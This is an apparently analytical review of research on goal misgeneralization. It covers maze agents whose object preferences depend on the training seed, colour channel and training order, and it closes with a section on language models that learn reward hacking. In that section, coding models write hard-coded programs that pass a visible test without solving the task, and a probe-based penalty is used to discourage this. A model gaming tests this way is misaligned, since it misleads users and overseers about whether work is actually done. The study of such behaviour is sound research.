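They measured preference as the share of episodes in which the agent reached a given object first. But an agent can step on one object by accident on its way to the other. To see how often this happens, they put an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. An agent that pursues only the line should therefore reach it first in about 80% of episodes, so they counted 80% as a full preference. A share of 50% means no preference, and 20% means a full preference for the other object.

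They measured capability by average episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96. The average can make an agent that is competent in most mazes but gets stuck in the rest look very poor, though they found this was rare.

### Red, green and blue lines

The first test repeated the original choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and remained capable. Several had no preference but still navigated well. On its own, this result would support Langosco and colleagues' conclusion that training on a yellow line produces agents that generalize by color.

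The next test used the same 100 agents but replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. For example, Agent-3016 went for the green line and Agent-3472 went for the yellow gem (the numbers are their training seeds). Both agents were fully capable, and their training had differed only in the seed.

When the line was blue, the agents preferred the gem, and some of them lost part of their ability to navigate.

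The same agents that nearly agreed when the line was red disagreed when it was green. The consistency across seeds in the original experiment may therefore have depended on the researchers happening to choose a red line. Agreement between runs on a single off-distribution test is weak evidence that the runs have the same disposition.

### Color channels

The network receives each image as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, called the red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow has the value 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through one channel and ignore the others.

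This is easiest to follow on a black background, where all three color channels are 0 and an object is visible only in the channels that make up its color.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
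| Blue line | Invisible | Invisible | Visible |

Suppose an agent has learned to find the yellow line through the green channel alone. If the choice is between a red line and a yellow gem, it can detect only the gem, so it would seem to prefer yellow even though it cannot tell yellow from green. If the choice is between a green line and a yellow gem, it can detect both. An agent that uses only the red channel can detect both objects in the first case but only the gem in the second.

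Ramanauskas and Şimşek hypothesize that the agents that chose the green line had learned through the green channel, and that those that chose the gem instead had learned through the red channel. They attribute the near-agreement in the red-line test to the background textures of the original mazes. These textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, so objects stand out more in some channels than in others.

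To test this, they trained 100 new agents on mazes with black backgrounds. The results of the red-line and green-line tests were then much closer, as the hypothesis predicts. The difference between the two tests also disappeared with grey backgrounds, although many more agents lost some of their ability to navigate.

They also had the black-background agents choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two colors. Many had no strong preference, possibly because they had learned through both channels. The agents that preferred red navigated slightly worse in this test than those that preferred green, perhaps because of the colors of the maze walls or of the mouse that represents the agent.

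On a black background, the yellow line looks the same in the red and green channels, so a detector that uses either one should earn about the same reward. Similarly, the reward in Hanabi could not favor one color labeling over another. In the maze, the rewards may not be exactly equal, because the walls and the mouse can look different in the two channels. The choice of channel also changes which object a maze agent walks to, whereas Hanabi agents with different conventions all pursue a high score.

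### What the channels leave unexplained

If the channels explain the preference for the gem, agents that choose the green line over the red line should also choose the yellow gem over the red line, because both choices rely on green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a straight line to the two preferences across the 100 black-background agents. One preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56), which is a correlation of about 0.75. This is reasonably strong, but weaker than they had expected.

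Sampling error cannot explain the remaining 44%, because with 1,000 mazes per agent, the standard error of a choice rate is at most √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Part of the gap could come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. But some agents behaved in ways that relying on one channel cannot explain. Agent-8894 preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that relied only on green would not have detected the red line and should have gone to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent may have learned the line's shape and also favored green, though less strongly.

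Shape probably matters to other agents too. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that responded only to brightness in that channel would have no reason to choose the line. The agents that preferred the green line must have responded to something else, most likely its shape. So the seed may determine which channel an agent uses, but the agent can still distinguish shapes within that channel.

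Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line was visible only in the red channel, so the agents could not learn through different channels, and the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, which the researchers say they cannot explain.

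In other tests of the same agents, which offered a choice between a red line and a green or blue one, some agents reached the red line first in more than 80% of episodes. An agent that headed for the red line and ignored the other would do so less often, because it would sometimes step on the other line by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the agents above 80% were avoiding the unfamiliar lines, perhaps because they treated them as walls. If so, some agents may have gone to the red gem because the yellow line contained green, which no goal object in their training had contained. This is speculative, but it would mean that the seed affects both which channel an agent uses and how it responds to colors it never had to deal with.

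The conclusion that the behavior comes from an arbitrary choice of color channel is well supported as the main explanation for the yellow-line agents, but incomplete. The evidence that the outcome depends on the seed is stronger than the evidence for why it does, because it comes directly from comparing the agents and doesn't depend on the channel hypothesis.

### 512 agents and a search for outliers

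Ramanauskas and Şimşek had noticed a few unusual agents in each batch, so they trained a larger batch of 512 to look for more. The goal was a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three color channels, which gave the agents more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, and recorded its preference and average episode length for each pair, giving 22 numbers per agent.

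One test offered a yellow line and a white gem, and the gem matched the training color. Of the 512 agents, Agent-439 was the only highly capable one that strongly preferred the gem. An agent that relied mainly on the blue channel would behave this way, because yellow contains no blue, but the cause is unknown. In the original experiment, by contrast, agents usually chose the object that matched the training color.

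Other agents were odd in different ways:

- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were a single-channel color (red, green or blue), but strongly favored purple lines.
- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored blue.
- Agent-2505 had no color preference and was highly capable in every test.
- Agent-9510 lost much of its ability to navigate when a maze contained two white lines.

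Agent-1983, from the batch trained on a red line, capably pursued a blue line when given a choice between blue and green, although neither color had been part of its goal.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found these agents by searching the results afterwards with clustering and outlier-detection programs, and by sorting the agents on the 22 numbers and measures derived from them. With so many measures, some agent is bound to look extreme on each. One agent on their list preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its choice rates were all between 45% and 50%, so they consider this circular preference almost certainly a statistical artefact.

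Agent-439's preference is unlikely to be an artefact of that kind, because it was strong and held over 1,000 mazes. But the search makes its frequency hard to interpret. If another agent had been unique in a different test, it would have become the example instead, so "1 in 512" is not an estimate of a probability that anyone set out to measure. Estimating that probability properly would require training a new batch and counting only the agents that prefer the white gem. Strange behavior of any kind is more common, since the list contains ten of the 512 agents including the artefact, but the figure depends on what one counts as strange. Someone who had trained only ten agents would very probably not have found one like Agent-439.

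### How much the maze can show

The seed set both the network's initial weights and the mazes that the agent trained on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not vary the two separately, the way Nagarajan and colleagues did with sources of chance in Breakout, so we cannot tell which one made the agents differ. In the textured mazes, some agents may have seen more backgrounds on which one channel stood out. Such differences should mostly average out over ten million steps, but early experience can have a lasting effect, as the work on primacy bias found. Agents trained on black backgrounds also differed in which object they preferred, even though their backgrounds did not vary.

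Either way, every agent within a batch had the same reward function, and no training maze offered a choice between two possible goals.

Preference meant only which object the agent reached first. This measure cannot distinguish seeking one object from avoiding the other, as the agents trained on red lines show. A rate of 50% is also ambiguous, since an agent might respond equally to both objects or fail to detect either. Episode length helps separate these two cases, because an agent that can't see its goal usually takes longer. But when both objects were invisible, some agents needed only 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement, so they had evidently learned a way of searching that didn't depend on seeing the objects.

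The maze is also much simpler than the settings where goals would matter. Real images seldom contain objects that are visible in only one color channel, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their small maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn meaningful generalizations. The preference for color doesn't hold in all mazes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) also recorded which object an agent reached first, and found that shape usually mattered more than color. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence for any general rule about what agents learn from objects, but its follow-up better supports the narrower claim that one reward function can produce capable agents that go to different places.

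### Whether a color channel is a goal

Agents that use different color channels may differ in what they can perceive rather than in their goals. If someone who can't distinguish red from green fetches the wrong ball, we conclude that they misidentified it, not that they wanted a different one. Similarly, an agent that relies on the green channel may walk past a red line because it can't detect the line.

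This distinction doesn't matter under the definition Shah and colleagues use. They count a model's behavior as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally or has anything like a desire for it. By this standard, Agent-3016 and Agent-3472 had different goals in the green-line test. The definition is useful for predicting where an agent will go, and a designer who wanted lines would have the same problem whatever caused the agent to choose the gem. But the definition ignores internal states, so meeting it doesn't show that the agents had different values.

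Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal test. They compare how probable an agent's path τ would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. The first of these is

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

where the sum runs over possible reward functions R, and η(R) is how plausible each one was beforehand. On a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former position was goal-directed, and only 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random.

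The same approach is less helpful for deciding which goal an agent has. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal R after observing a path τ is proportional to p(τ | R) × η(R), where η(R) is the goal's prior probability. "Seek yellow things", "seek things that are bright in the green channel" and "avoid red lines" all predict that the agent will walk to the gem in the original experiment. If they predict it equally well, the observation doesn't change their relative probabilities, so the answer depends on the prior. The green-line test helps because the first two goals make different predictions there.

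An agent's goal can always be described more finely. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a mouse that runs toward some cheese. It might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. This may be too pessimistic for practical purposes, since each new pair of objects in the maze ruled out some descriptions of what the agents were doing. But they are right that a finite set of tests cannot rule out every alternative.

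*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to design new environments, which is easy with a maze. The agent must also maximize its utility optimally and generalize perfectly to those environments. Several of the maze agents clearly did not, since they got lost when the line changed color.

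An agent may not have a single goal. PPO trains one part of the network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. Langosco and colleagues let their CoinRun agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The estimated reward was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, yet the agent kept going right and passed through the wall in all 114 trials in which it reached it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined the internals of another of their agents, which had trained with cheese in the top-right corner of the maze. It concluded that the network pursues multiple goals. In some mazes the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals,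 and that how the agents chose between these goals was often inexplicable.

The best evidence for a difference in values would come from agents that can detect both objects but choose different ones. Agent-8894 comes closest to providing this. It went to the red line rather than the gem, and to the green line rather than the red one, so it apparently responded to both colors and ranked them. However, the researchers picked it out afterwards, and it might have been avoiding the gem. Offering it each object alone would show whether it approaches all three.

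## Maze agents whose preferences were predicted from their training history

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explained their agents' preferences only after observing them. Brown and Young tried to predict such preferences from the list of objects each agent had trained on. They had considerable success, but the reward provided only a small part of the information they needed.

### 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects

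Each maze was an 8 × 8 grid in which every square had a 20% chance of being a wall. Brown and Young put the agent and a goal object, such as a red cross, on random empty squares and rewarded the agent for reaching the object. The agent received an image of the maze as input and learned by PPO, using a convolutional network (a type designed for images) with 4.8 million weights.

Some agents trained on a single goal. Others trained on one goal, then continued from the resulting network with another goal. In some training stages, the maze also contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal. Each training goal was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue. For testing, Brown and Young added the color green and two shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. The four colors and six shapes made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested 298 agents on every pair and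 recorded how often each agent reached one object, the other or neither.

### Preferences on a single scale

An agent's choices across 276 pairs need not be consistent. It could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. To check for this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If two objects have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A with probability

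1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 100 points means A wins 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means 91%. "Neither" counts as an option with a score of zero, so an agent usually leaves alone an object that scores well below zero.

They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding those where the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. Any one training goal appears in only 23 of the 276 pairs, so the agents' tendency to go to the object they had trained on can't fully explain their consistency.

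A single Elo score per object averages over mazes, so it can't capture how an agent's choice can depend on the layout. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* took the agent that had trained with cheese near the top-right corner and tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even when path lengths were equal, although the agent could not walk through walls.

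### What agents kept from training

Shape usually mattered more than color, but not for every goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature, and agents trained on black goals chose by shape.

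Preferences from the first stage persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and had gained a preference for crosses. Across all two-stage agents without distractors, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in otherwise matching agents whose first goal lacked them.

Early training could also prevent a new preference from forming. When an agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. In the training curves, performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some runs it didn't drop, because the new goal shared a feature the agent already pursued. This suggests that an agent that already goes to red objects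 can reach a red cross without learning anything about crosses.

The order of the two goals mattered when they shared a feature. The cross shape often scored much lower if it appeared in the second goal instead of the first. Brown and Young saw no strong order effects when the goals shared no features.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

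1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one per color and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and eight zeros.
2. Represent the agent by ten latent numbers, w, which all start at the same value.
3. Calculate the value of an object as v = φ · Sw. The saliency matrix S is a ten-by-ten table that is the same for every agent. It determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects another.
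4. Convert values into choices. The probability of choosing A over B is e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
5. Simulate a training stage by changing w in 100 small steps, each of which increases p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the goal, h(p) is its entropy and τ sets the weight of the entropy term.
6. For a second stage, start from the resulting w and repeat step 5 with the new goal.

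"Value" here means a number that summarizes choices, not something Brown and Young looked for inside the networks. They fitted 57 numbers (55 entries of S, plus τ and the initial w) by adjusting them until the simulated choices resembled the observed ones.

Without a distractor, each step changes w in proportion to

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

The first factor reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so learning stops there. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a final value of about 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal. The last factor sets the direction of the change. S determines how the increase in value is divided among a goal's features, and the reward does not affect this division.

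### An example with two features

Suppose the only features that matter are red and cross, with saliencies of 1 and 2 and no interaction between them. Both latent numbers start at zero, and τ = 0.5, so training stops when the goal's value reaches 2.

An agent now trains on a red cross. The direction of change is (1, 2), so the cross number grows twice as fast as the red one. Training ends when the total value reaches 2, at w = (0.4, 0.8), where red has a value of 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 and cross a value of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the agent then encounters a blue cross and a red ring, and neither blue nor the ring shape has any value, it goes to the cross 67% of the time, the ring 20% and neither 13%.

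The table adds a stage of training on a red ring, before or after the red cross.

| Training history | Value of red | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 2 | 1.6 |

In the second row, the ring stage raises the value of red to 2. The red cross then already has a value of 2, so the agent learns nothing about its shape. In the third row, the agent learns about crosses first and keeps what it learned. Both two-stage agents trained on the same two goals with the same rewards, but only the one in the third row would seek out a blue cross. Psychologists who study animal conditioning call this effect blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

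Geometrically, the settings of w that give the red cross a value of 2 form a line, w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, and training moves w from its starting point to the nearest point on that line. With more features, the line becomes a hyperplane, and each new stage projects w onto another hyperplane. Stages interfere only if their directions overlap, so the model predicts that order has little effect for goals that share no feature.

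*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) showed that linear regression models behave the same way when they learn several tasks in sequence. When a model has more weights than the data can determine, infinitely many settings fit a task perfectly, and gradient descent from the previous solution converges to the nearest of them. The analysis also suggests that order should stop mattering when the tasks are repeated enough. Each move to the nearest solution brings the weights closer to the smallest solution that fits every task, or at least no further away. In the example, that solution is (2, 0), and an agent that kept alternating between the red cross and the red ring would approach it whichever came first. Evron and colleagues warn that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow, and Brown and Young's agents went through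 each stage only once.

The fitted matrix S reproduces the difference between the red cross and the red diamond. If w starts at zero, training on the red cross gives red a value of about 0.47 and cross 0.97. Training on the red diamond gives red 0.80 and diamond 0.63, so color has the higher value. But Brown and Young fitted S partly to these same agents, so the agreement shows only that the model can describe them.

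### How well the model predicted

Brown and Young tested the model on new agents by holding out a quarter of the training histories at a time. They also fitted it to one-stage agents alone and predicted the preferences of two-stage agents. The error in the table is the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, averaged over tests, and lower is better. The simultaneous version ignores the order of the stages, and the memoryless version uses only the last stage. The diagonal version prevents training on one feature from affecting another, and the random baseline gives the three outcomes equal probability.

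| Version | Fitted to all agents | Held-out histories | Fitted to one-stage, tested on two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Simultaneous | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Diagonal | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Memoryless | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Random | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The last column is the hardest test, because the model was fitted without any agents that had a second stage. The model's error was about half that of the random baseline, which is good evidence that a new stage starts from the old preferences and changes them only as much as necessary. A model fitted to agents trained without distractors also predicted the preferences of agents trained with them (error of 0.154, against 0.366 for random guessing).

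The first stage clearly matters, since the memoryless version did much worse than the full model. These fits give weaker evidence that order matters. On held-out histories, the full model beat the simultaneous version by 0.002, less than the standard error of either figure. Brown and Young acknowledge that order accounts for a relatively small part of the variation. The direct comparisons of reversed histories are better evidence for order effects, which appeared mainly for goals that shared a feature.

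The model picked the preferred object in 87.71% of the pairs that were not near-ties. When Brown and Young set aside the cases where an agent reached neither object and compared only the two objects' shares, the model's accuracy fell to 79.03%. A coin flip would get 50%. Some of the model's success therefore comes from predicting whether an agent would reach either object.

### Training order in other systems

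Training order also affects language models. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examined three ways to further train a language model: imitating example answers, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and learning from a teacher model's feedback on the student's own answers. Applying two of these methods in the opposite order generally produced a different model. In one comparison, models trained by imitation and by teacher feedback had the same accuracy but responded very differently to the same kind of reinforcement learning afterwards. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their earlier scores, just as nobody can tell from a maze agent's success at reaching a red cross whether it will learn anything from a blue one.

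Training order seems to matter less in some pretrained systems. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train robot-control models, pretrained on images and language, on a series of tasks. Performance stayed stable when the researchers changed the task order. But they measured success on the tasks, and Brown and Young's agents also mostly succeeded at their goals whatever the order. Stable performance therefore doesn't show whether task order would change how the robots act off-distribution.

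### What the reward contributes

Brown and Young's results are consistent with reward underdetermining learned behavior. They predict what an agent will pursue from its training history, but the reward is only one input to the prediction. In their model, the reward for reaching a red cross fixes the combined value of "red" and "cross" but doesn't affect how that value is divided between them. If the two saliencies in the example were swapped, the same reward would give red a value of 1.6 and cross a value of 0.4, and the agent would usually go to the red ring instead of the blue cross.

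The reward function alone is therefore not enough to make the prediction. Brown and Young got S from about 82,000 test results for agents of the same design in the same kind of maze. Training has more influence on how the value is divided when the maze contains a distractor. An agent that has to reach a red cross and not a red ring earns reward for responding to shape, but only because the designer put both objects in the maze.

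Brown and Young interpret the matrix S as showing how similarly the network architecture treats different objects, and they attribute the advantage of shape to convolutional networks. Their results suggest the environment matters too. Black had a fitted strength of 1.6, compared with 4.5 for red and 4.8 for blue, most likely because black objects resembled the walls. Training the same architecture in a maze with red walls would presumably produce a different S.

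Work on image classifiers supports this mixed explanation. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested whether a trained classifier treated an unfamiliar object as more similar to one that matched its shape or one that matched its color. They found a preference for shape, which they attribute to the architecture and the training images together. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) found that small convolutional networks can learn such a preference from as few as six examples each of eight kinds of object. If shape saliency is partly learned, S may not carry over to agents with the same architecture but different training data.

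### One seed per training history

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. They argue that the many combinations of colors and shapes serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. This is reasonable for averages, since dozens of agents trained on some kind of cross can show that crosses are salient. But without repeated runs, they couldn't measure how much two agents with the same history would differ. The model can't represent such a difference either, because its only input is the history.

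Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line, and about half later went to a yellow line and half to a red gem. A model like Brown and Young's would have to give all 100 the same prediction. If it predicted an even split, it would describe the group correctly but be wrong about most individual agents.

Results from image classifiers are more encouraging. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies of one classifier from different initial weights. All of them favored shape, choosing the shape match in an average of 62.8% of tests, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the training task, so accuracy could not explain the differences. One standard deviation is only two or three of the 50 sets of test images, though Ritter and colleagues call the variability large. The seed changed the strength of the preference but not its direction.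 However, these classifiers learned from a fixed set of labeled images, so they lacked the feedback that makes reinforcement learning runs diverge.

Brown and Young's figures put a rough upper limit on the effect of the seed. They also fitted a separate value for each feature directly to each agent's observed choices, which reduced the error to 0.125, compared with 0.151 for the model that uses only the training history. If the seed changed how much an agent valued red or crosses, the direct fit would capture the change and the history-based model would miss it. The gap of 0.026 between the two errors is about a tenth of the direct fit's improvement over random guessing. With a separate value for each of the 24 objects, the error falls to 0.092, and the gap is about a fifth of the improvement over random guessing. Seed differences and mistakes in the model together produce these gaps, and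 one run per history is not enough to separate them.

Seeds thus seem to have mattered less in these mazes, on average, than the choice of training goals. One possible reason is that red, green and blue each appeared in a single color channel, so agents could not learn the same color through different channels, as they could with yellow. The limit is an average, so a few agents could still have had very unusual preferences. It also covers predictions of whether an agent would reach either object at all. For the choice between the two objects alone, the model's error was 0.075, compared with 0.142 for random guessing and 0.051 for Elo scores fitted to each agent's own choices and tested on held-out pairs. The difference between the model's error and the Elo scores' error is about a quarter of the Elo scores' improvement over random guessing, so the seed could matter somewhat more for that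 choice.

The effect of the seed may also depend on the training history. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) trained agents on six segments of the game's first level. In the usual order, they took 2,771 episodes on average to reach a 50% win rate, with a standard deviation of 133. In reverse order, which put the hardest segments early, the average was 6,586 and the standard deviation 2,865. The reversed runs ended with an average win rate of 48.5%, but four of the ten finished below 10%. These agents differed in skill rather than in what they pursued, but preferences could vary in the same way. Some histories might lead agents from nearly every seed to prefer the same object, while others might leave the choice to chance. Testing this would require training several agents on each history.

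## Language models that cheat in some training runs and not in others

Brown and Young's maze agents began with random weights, so their preferences came entirely from one or two stages of training in mazes. Before a language model starts reinforcement learning, developers have already trained it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text (pretraining), and usually then to imitate good answers. Every reinforcement learning run starts from a copy of the resulting model, so the runs don't differ in their initial weights. Differences in initial weights caused the largest spread of scores on Breakout.

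For a language model, the observation is the text so far, an action is the next word or part of a word, and the reward often comes from a program that checks the finished answer. If the check is incomplete, the model can earn a high reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Models learn to do this in some runs but not in others, even with the same reward and starting model.

### What a shared starting model leaves to chance

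Developers often leave the pretrained weights alone and train a small addition to them. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way of doing this, each weight matrix W becomes

W + cBA

where A and B are thin matrices and c is a constant. The usual recipe fills A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero at first, and every run begins with exactly the same policy. The seed can still affect the numbers in A, the order of the training problems and the answers that the model samples.

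Identical starting weights did little to equalize the robot-control scores in Bjorck and colleagues' paired runs. But those networks had learned almost nothing when the runs separated, while a pretrained model already has most of its skills. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, give some evidence that fine-tuned models stay close to their common origin. They trained coding models from one starting model with different rewards, then mixed the weights of two trained models:

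θ = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

In the main experiment, the mixtures solved about as many hard problems as the two originals for any α between −0.5 and 1.5, a range that extends well past both originals. If the two runs had reorganized the network in unrelated ways, averaging their weights would probably have produced a broken model.

Sampled answers remain a large source of chance. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it, which has the model answer each problem several times and compares each answer with the rest of its group. The advantage of answer i is

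Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

and the algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one answer in eight earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight earn the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

A hack can therefore spread only after the model has happened to produce it. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model produces hacks before any reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, took shortcuts in 22% of its attempts at a set of coding problems when the prompt said that printing the expected outputs was acceptable. Without that permission, the rate was 0.9%. If all problems were equally easy to hack, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one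 shortcut 86% of the time with permission and 7% without it.

A run of 120 such groups would almost certainly include a shortcut with either prompt, so luck would mainly affect how early the first one appeared. Luck matters more for rarer hacks. If the model tries a hack once in 10,000 attempts, only about 9% of runs of that length would sample it, and the other runs could not learn it, no matter how much reward the hack would have earned.

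### Ten runs with one visible test

Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model, to write short Python programs, with ten seeds for each of two reward functions. The prompt showed the model one test that its program had to pass, and the remaining tests stayed hidden. The reward was

r = V − 0.003 × (length in characters / 100) − λψ

where V is 1 if the program passes the visible test and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the task is to find the largest of three numbers, and the visible test checks that the answer for 2, 9 and 4 is 9. A program that always returns 9 gets V = 1, and so does a correct one.

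The last term is a penalty for cheating. ψ is the probability that the program cheats, as estimated by a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal states. To calculate it, the researchers append the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes" to the model's program, run the model on this text, and apply the probe. On labeled examples that it had not trained on, the probe gave a cheating program a higher score than an honest one 97.8% of the time. λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0 there is no penalty, and with λ = 10 a program with ψ = 1 loses ten times what it can gain by passing the test. Changing λ changes the reward function, so the effect of the seed appears in the differences between runs with the same λ.

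After 120 training steps, the researchers tested each model on 60 new problems and sorted the runs into three groups. A run had collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems. It was hacking if its pass rate on the visible test exceeded its pass rate on all tests by more than 0.3 (18 problems). They called the rest honest. Without the collapsed group, a model that passed nothing would count as honest, because both its pass rates would be zero. The table gives the number of problems out of 60.

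| Seed | λ = 0: visible test | λ = 0: all tests | λ = 0: end state | λ = 10: visible test | λ = 10: all tests | λ = 10: end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1 | Hacking | 33 | 23 | Honest |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Collapsed | 25 | 14 | Honest |
| 2 | 58 | 1 | Hacking | 28 | 22 | Honest |
| 3 | 56 | 1 | Hacking | 28 | 23 | Honest |
| 4 | 59 | 1 | Hacking | 0 | 0 | Collapsed |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Collapsed | 41 | 21 | Hacking |
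| 6 | 60 | 1 | Hacking | 33 | 27 | Honest |
| 7 | 60 | 1 | Hacking | 55 | 4 | Hacking |
| 8 | 54 | 1 | Hacking | 27 | 21 | Honest |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | Honest | 31 | 16 | Honest |

Without the penalty, seven runs hacked, two collapsed and one was honest. With it, two hacked, one collapsed and seven were honest. The penalty very likely helped, but with ten runs per condition, the drop in hacking could still be chance (p ≈ 0.07 by Fisher's exact test).

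### What the end states mean

"Honest" is a misleading label for the one run without a penalty that received it. That run passed the visible test on five problems and the full set of tests on none, so it never produced a correct program. It wasn't labeled as hacking because it passed too few visible tests for the gap to reach 18. Among the runs without a penalty, every one that learned to get the reward did so by hacking, and the other three mostly failed to get it.

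The reward function explains this agreement. A correct program and a program that returns 9 both pass the visible test, but the cheating one is shorter. If it has 40 characters and the correct one has 200, their rewards are 0.9988 and 0.9940. GRPO magnifies this small difference because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with four programs of each kind, the short ones have an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, exactly as if only the short ones had passed the test. Assuming these runs normalized rewards this way, as the paper's other experiments did, the length penalty would have pushed the model steadily toward the hack even on problems it could solve. Hacking is also the only way to get any reward on problems that are too hard for the model.

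The runs at λ = 0 are therefore poor evidence for underdetermination. The hack earned the highest reward, every successful run learned it, and the collapsed runs failed to optimize the reward.

With the penalty, the successful runs differ, though by less than their labels suggest. Seed 5 counts as hacking because its gap is 20 problems, two more than the cutoff, while seed 9 counts as honest with a gap of 15. Seed 5 also solved more problems completely than seeds 1 and 9 did. Ordinary bugs can produce a gap as well as cheating, and Jiang and colleagues note that their labels do not show that a model is honest in any deeper sense.

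Seed 7 is an outlier because it passed the visible test on 55 problems but all tests on only four, while none of the seven honest runs passed the visible test on more than 33. Whether this is underdetermination depends on how the probe scored seed 7's programs, which the paper doesn't report. If the probe missed the hacks, seed 7 earned about 0.9 per problem, more than any honest run could, and the other nine runs failed to find the best available strategy. If the probe detected them, seed 7 lost far more in penalties than it gained and is the run that failed. Its reward would match the honest runs' reward only if the probe's scores fell in a narrow range between these cases.

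Training led seed 7 to a different strategy from the other runs, much as it led one HalfCheetah agent to run on its back. This comparison holds whether or not the reward ranked the strategies equally, though they were probably not tied the way the Hanabi conventions were. The reward function would have been little help in predicting whether this run would cheat.

### Behavior that appears at different times

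All the end states in the table come from step 120. In a larger experiment, Jiang and colleagues followed ten runs for three times as long, and many of the early differences between them were temporary.

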